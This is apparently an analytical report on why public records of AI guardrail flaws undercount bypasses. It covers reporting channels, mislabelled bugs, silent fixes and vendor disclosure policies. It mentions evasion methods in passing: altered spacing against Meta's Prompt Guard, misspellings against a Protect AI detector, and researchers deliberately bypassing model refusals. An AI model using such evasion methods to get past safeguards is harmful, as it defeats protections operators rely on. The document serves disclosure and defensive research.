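Suppose guardrail software contains 100 flaws that let an attacker run code and 100 bypasses, and the public record contains 60 of the code execution flaws and 10 of the bypasses. Code execution would then make up 86% of the record (60 of 70 entries) but only half of the actual flaws. A company that divided its effort according to the record would spend six hours on code execution for every hour on bypasses.

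Small losses at each step can produce a gap like this. A flaw can drop out at six points: nobody notices it, the finder doesn't report it, the report stays private, someone files it as an ordinary bug, a maintainer closes it as expected behaviour, or the project fixes it without a notice. If each point removes 32% of the remaining bypasses, about 10 of the 100 remain at the end (100 × 0.68⁶). If each removes 8% of the remaining code execution flaws, about 61 do.

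Selection bias can also create a false trend. If a large vendor starts paying for reports of bypasses, the number recorded each year could rise from 10 to 20 even if the software is no worse. An analyst could correct for this by dividing each year's count by the share of flaws recorded that year, but nobody knows those shares for guardrails.

### Bypasses that nobody notices

Operators hear about a guardrail's false alarms much more often than about its misses. A customer whose harmless message is blocked may well complain, but someone whose harmful message gets through has no reason to, and the request looks ordinary in the log. The flaws most likely to go unnoticed are a detector's misses and checks that are skipped on only one path, as LiteLLM's were for complete answers.

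There is little direct evidence about this loss because undiscovered bypasses can't be counted directly. Two testers working separately can make a rough estimate of the total for one product. Suppose one finds 20 bypasses and the other finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second tester found a quarter of the first tester's bypasses, so her 15 are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be 60. Together they found 30, so about 30 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. For guardrails, the estimate is likely to be too low because testers tend to try the same well-known tricks, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

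### Researchers who don't tell the provider

Some people who find a bypass use it in other work and never report it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present LLM agents for penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses). Models often refuse such work. In nine of the papers (17%), the researchers reported deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentions telling the provider. In three more, the researchers chose a model for its weaker safeguards.

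These safeguards were probably mostly the models' own refusals, not separate guardrail software. The habit is still relevant because a researcher who needs an agent to start work has the same reason to bypass either. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers see a bypass as a by-product not worth reporting, but the only paper in the audit that found a conventional vulnerability reported it to the vendor. Three papers describe contacting a provider about dangerous capabilities, though not about a bypass.

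Nine papers are a small sample to generalize from. If 28% of such papers mentioned a report to the provider, a sample of nine would still contain none about one time in twenty. The audit also covers only what the papers state, as Happe and Cito stress, so some researchers may have reported to the provider without mentioning it.

Academic conferences could change this. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Four ask for coordinated disclosure when a paper has found vulnerabilities, but a researcher who doesn't consider a bypass a vulnerability could follow those rules without reporting it. Happe and Cito therefore recommend that researchers report bypasses to the provider as well.

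### Reports that stay private

A privately reported flaw enters the public record only if someone later publishes an advisory or a CVE record.

Many projects don't tell people where to send a private report. Kanaji, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, classified 711 issues about SECURITY.md, the file in which projects on GitHub explain how to report a vulnerability. In 79.5% of them, someone asked the project to add the file. Some may have had a flaw to report, while others may have just wanted the project to follow good practice. HiddenLayer had to wait eight days for an address where it could report the `eval` flaw in Guardrails AI.

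*On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) found that email is the main reporting route in the 679 open-source projects it covered, and outsiders can't search a maintainer's inbox. It also found that some contributors disclose flaws publicly even where the maintainers ask for private reports, which puts users at risk but leaves a public record.

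Companies that sell AI products are no easier to reach. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found no public reporting channel at 36% of them. About 40% pay bug bounties, which are rewards for valid reports. Ten vendors run private programmes that only invited researchers can see.

A vulnerability report that reaches the right person and earns a reward may still not get a CVE record. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) examined 250 bounty reports about open-source software that had no CVE number. In 175 cases, nobody gave a reason. In 51, someone noted that a fix already existed, and one maintainer saw no need for a CVE to tell users to update. In 33, someone had asked for a number and got no answer, and in 24 the flaw seemed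 to pose little threat. Some reports fall into more than one group.

Flaws in hosted guardrails are especially likely to go unrecorded. If Amazon corrected a mistake in the guardrail service it runs for Bedrock, customers would have nothing to install, and an advisory would have no affected version to list. Amazon could finish the repair before any customer knew about the mistake.

### Security flaws filed as ordinary bugs

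A public report can still be hard to find if it has the wrong label. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read 7,401 reports from five Java projects and checked whether each label matched the work developers did in response. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were not about bugs. Some led to new features or documentation changes instead. Only 2.8% of feature requests turned out to describe a bug.

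Mislabeling depended heavily on which labels the tracker offered. In the two projects that used Bugzilla, which by default had fewer categories than Jira, 57% and 60% of the feature requests had the wrong label, compared with 0 to 9% in the three projects that used Jira. People who can't find a suitable category pick the nearest one, as advisory writers do with CWE types.

Labels have not become more reliable since. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026) checked five collections of bug reports that researchers use to test software tools, and on average 34.8% of the reports were not about bugs.

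These percentages depend on how the researchers define a bug. Herzig and his colleagues classified a change that brings an existing feature into line with its documentation as an improvement rather than a bug fix. LiteLLM's repair for guardrails that skipped complete answers might count as an improvement under that rule, although an operator whose output check never ran would call the skipped check a bug.

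For guardrails, filing a security flaw as an ordinary bug is the more serious mistake. *How to Better Distinguish Security Bug Reports* (2019) explains that people without security training sometimes do this because they don't recognise what they have found. The study cites a collection of 45,940 bug reports, of which 0.8%, or about 370, are labelled as security bugs. If 1% of the others were really security flaws, about 456 would be mislabelled, more than the number labelled correctly.

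*Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) looked in Mozilla's tracker for Firefox security defects that Mozilla had fixed without listing them in an advisory. The researchers couldn't read thousands of reports for every release, so they searched for security keywords and checked the matches by hand. This method would have missed any report that described a security problem in other words.

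In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025) looked for security discussions that keyword searches can miss. They collected about 2.2 million discussions about AI projects from GitHub and Hugging Face, including issues and pull requests. About 1% contained a term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". Using a classifier trained on hand-labelled posts, they identified 312,868 discussions (14%) that appeared to concern security. Only 320 of these, about one in a thousand, were linked to a CVE number.

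That ratio exaggerates the gap. Nguyen and colleagues count accidental failures as security problems. About a third of the 753 posts they read closely involved incompatible software, the most common group, such as a program that crashes on a file type it doesn't recognise. Few people would request a CVE number for that. One incident can also set off many discussions, and of the classifier's finds that the researchers checked, about 13% had nothing to do with security.

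Some posts do describe real guardrail failures. On Hugging Face, users of a prompt injection detector from the security company Protect AI reported that it missed attacks containing spelling mistakes. A similar flaw in Meta's Prompt Guard, involving spacing, got press coverage, but this one was reported in a discussion on the model's page.

Nguyen and colleagues also found few remedies for such problems. Their sample contains 164 mentions of problems with a model's input or output but only 33 of solutions. For conventional software, the figures are 945 and 369. Problems and solutions aren't matched case by case, so these counts don't give a repair rate, but the difference is large. Without a fix, a project has no safe version to announce in an advisory.

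### Reports closed as expected behaviour

A maintainer may accept every fact in a report and still close it because the software does what its developers intended. OpenAI reportedly did this with the request to check streamed answers in the Agents SDK. Herzig and colleagues read only reports that ended in a fix, so their figures can't show how often maintainers close reports for this reason.

Vendors settle many of these cases in advance through their disclosure policies. Only 18% of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied mention AI flaws in their policies. Among those that do, all nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data, a conventional harm, accept reports of it. Prompt injection is eligible in 10 of the 14 policies that mention it, jailbreaks in 3 of 11, and hallucinations, in which a model makes something up, in only 1 of 7.

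The vendors give different reasons, as these positions from 2025 show:

| Company | Position on AI flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Actively seeks reports about the safety of its Claude models |
| Microsoft | Publishes a separate severity scale for flaws in AI systems |
| Google | Rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, but has a separate channel for abuse risks |
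| Meta | Excludes results that nobody can reproduce consistently |
| OpenAI | Excludes some problems because it can't fix them directly |
| GitHub | Accepts some low risks in exchange for usability |
| Priceline | Decides case by case whether someone could exploit the flaw in a meaningful way |

Google's reason makes sense for a chatbot that only talks to the person who attacked it, but not for a guardrail that checks an agent's incoming email, because there the attacker is a stranger who harms someone else. Meta's requirement is hard to meet for a model judge, which can give different verdicts on the same text. A finder could address this by reporting how many of, say, 50 attempts succeeded. OpenAI's reason would exclude most misses by a trained classifier.

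All three reasons apply much more often to errors of judgement than to faults in ordinary code, so reports about classifiers and model judges are the most likely to be left out. A filter that never runs, by contrast, fails every time, and a developer can repair it. Guardrail projects also lack a common standard. n8n published an advisory for its judge's weak default instructions, while NVIDIA regarded similar weaknesses in its examples as something for developers to improve.

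Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle once a vendor accepts reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with publicly listed rewards for such flaws. Twenty pay the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine pay more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four pay less.

### Is a detector's miss a vulnerability?

Those who consider a guardrail bypass a vulnerability look at the result. Piao and colleagues explain that, on this view, a command that exposes private data counts as a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. An operator relies on a guardrail for protection, just as she relies on a password check. If an attacker gets past it, she has the same problem whatever kind of code it contains.

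Some people argue that a guardrail bypass shouldn't count as a vulnerability, because every classifier has an error rate that no patch can remove. If every missed sentence counted, the CVE catalogue would need endless entries. The CVE programme also defines a vulnerability by harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which many bypasses don't clearly cause.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "miss" for both an isolated error and a method that works repeatedly. A low score on one oddly worded threat belongs in a classifier's error rate. But the altered spacing that fooled the first Prompt Guard worked on almost any attack. Another tester could reproduce it from a one-line description, and Meta could test whether a new version resisted it. A method like this deserves an advisory when the product claims to block such attacks, even if the fix is a new model instead of a patch.

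Another answer is to give bypasses their own reporting system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute proposed this in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Professional Security, they suggest principles for safeguard bypass bounty programmes and disclosure programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they see OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties as a useful model. But they warn that sorting the reports takes effort, and that a company without sound security practices may not handle them properly.

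Longpre and colleagues made broader proposals in 2025. Piao and colleagues summarise them as standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. Standard reports would make bypasses easier to compare, and legal protection might persuade more finders to report what they find. Among vendors with a disclosure policy, 67% of those that mention AI promise researchers some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of the rest.

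Passing reports along the supply chain would help when one method defeats several products, because the finder wouldn't have to locate and persuade each vendor separately. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, similarly describes universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any request, as a coordination problem rather than a single vendor's bug. It also advises companies to decide how they will handle AI findings before they receive so many reports that they have to.

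### Fixes without a notice

A maintainer can fix a reported flaw without telling anyone that it affected security. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 vulnerabilities in libraries from Maven, the main collection of shared Java software. For 361 of them (43%), the fix was silent, meaning the code change contained no public information about the vulnerability and no link to any.

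Developers often leave security out of a fix's description deliberately. Guidelines for coordinated disclosure advise them to do so, according to *Fixseeker* (2025). n8n's description of one fix, "Improve Guardrails validation", doesn't mention security.

Hasan and colleagues found the vulnerabilities they studied through CVE records, so the 43% doesn't count fixes that nobody ever announced. It does show that quiet repairs are routine, and if the maintainer then forgets to publish a notice or sees no need for one, the flaw leaves almost no trace. The fixes most likely to go unannounced are those that look like normal maintenance, such as new wording in a judge's prompt, a different default threshold, or LiteLLM's repair for complete answers.

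A missing notice may harm users less than one would expect. Hasan and colleagues observed 1,677 cases in which a project switched to a fixed version of a library. In 85% of them, the switch came after the vulnerability had appeared in the National Vulnerability Database. But in a sample of the pull requests and issues connected with these upgrades, only 7% mentioned the vulnerability. Most projects seem to have picked up the fix in a routine update, not in response to the notice.

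Automatic updates made a larger difference. In projects that had set Dependabot to propose new versions as they came out, the median delay between release and upgrade was 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days without Dependabot. Well-run projects may be more likely to use such a tool, so the tool probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Only 8.5% of the upgrades happened with this setting on. Operators who upgrade a guardrail only in response to an advisory will miss many silent fixes that they would get by updating every week or two.

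### Entries that inflate the record

Popularity inflates the record, because software with more users and testers gets more reports. Nguyen and colleagues found an average of 2.55 security reports for each base model on Hugging Face and 1.69 for each model derived from another. Google's gemma-2b had 80 discussions of all kinds, while a specialised version had 3. The derived models may have inherited many of the same weaknesses, with fewer people to notice them. LiteLLM's long list of recorded flaws is probably partly due to its popularity too.

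Researchers also have reasons to report as many flaws as possible. Bounties pay them, and a CVE credited to them can help them find work. A company such as Robust Intelligence can advertise its own product by publishing weaknesses in a competitor's product.

AI has made plausible reports much easier to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in 2026 after the share of reports they could confirm as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April, the share had recovered to about 16%.

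These figures come from *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), which also examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Reports written with AI tended to be more complete but were not necessarily more valid, so maintainers can no longer take a neat, detailed report as a sign that the finder understands the problem. Bad reports inflate the number of issues in the tracker and delay volunteers' work on good reports.

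Some flaws are listed more than once. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* examined 250 GitHub advisories without a CVE number and found that 17 (6.8%) had been withdrawn as duplicates. Duplicates that no one has noticed are harder to remove. For example, PT Security's database lists n8n's bypass twice, and a program that removes duplicates by number would still count both entries.

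Incident databases have the opposite bias to advisories. Piao and colleagues examined 320 entries from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their study. Most concerned harmful or misleading content, whereas the vendors' policies and academic research concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, which favours events that make a good story, such as a chatbot insulting a customer, over less visible failures, such as a filter that has stopped working.

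Some catalogues base their entries on research papers rather than reports about a particular product. For example, Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing LLM applications, based its entry *LLM Guardrail Evasion* on a single preprint about evading detectors. The entry names guardrails from Microsoft, Meta, Protect AI, NVIDIA and Vijil, says the list is incomplete, and suggests that other products with similar detectors are probably vulnerable too.

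The entry has an identifier that looks like a CVE number, but Promptfoo says it is only internal. The entry has no severity rating, and nobody has documented an independent reproduction of the results. The only affected versions it lists are two of Protect AI's detector, so an operator who uses Prompt Guard can't tell whether the entry applies to Meta's newer model. The field for evaluated models lists three general-purpose models and none of the named guardrails.

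Developers can use such an entry to decide which kinds of attack to test for, but it is much less useful for counting flaws. Counting it as one flaw obscures the number of products involved, while counting each product separately treats one paper's results as half a dozen confirmed vulnerabilities. A tally of product flaws should leave these entries out until a vendor or a second tester has confirmed the problem in a particular version.
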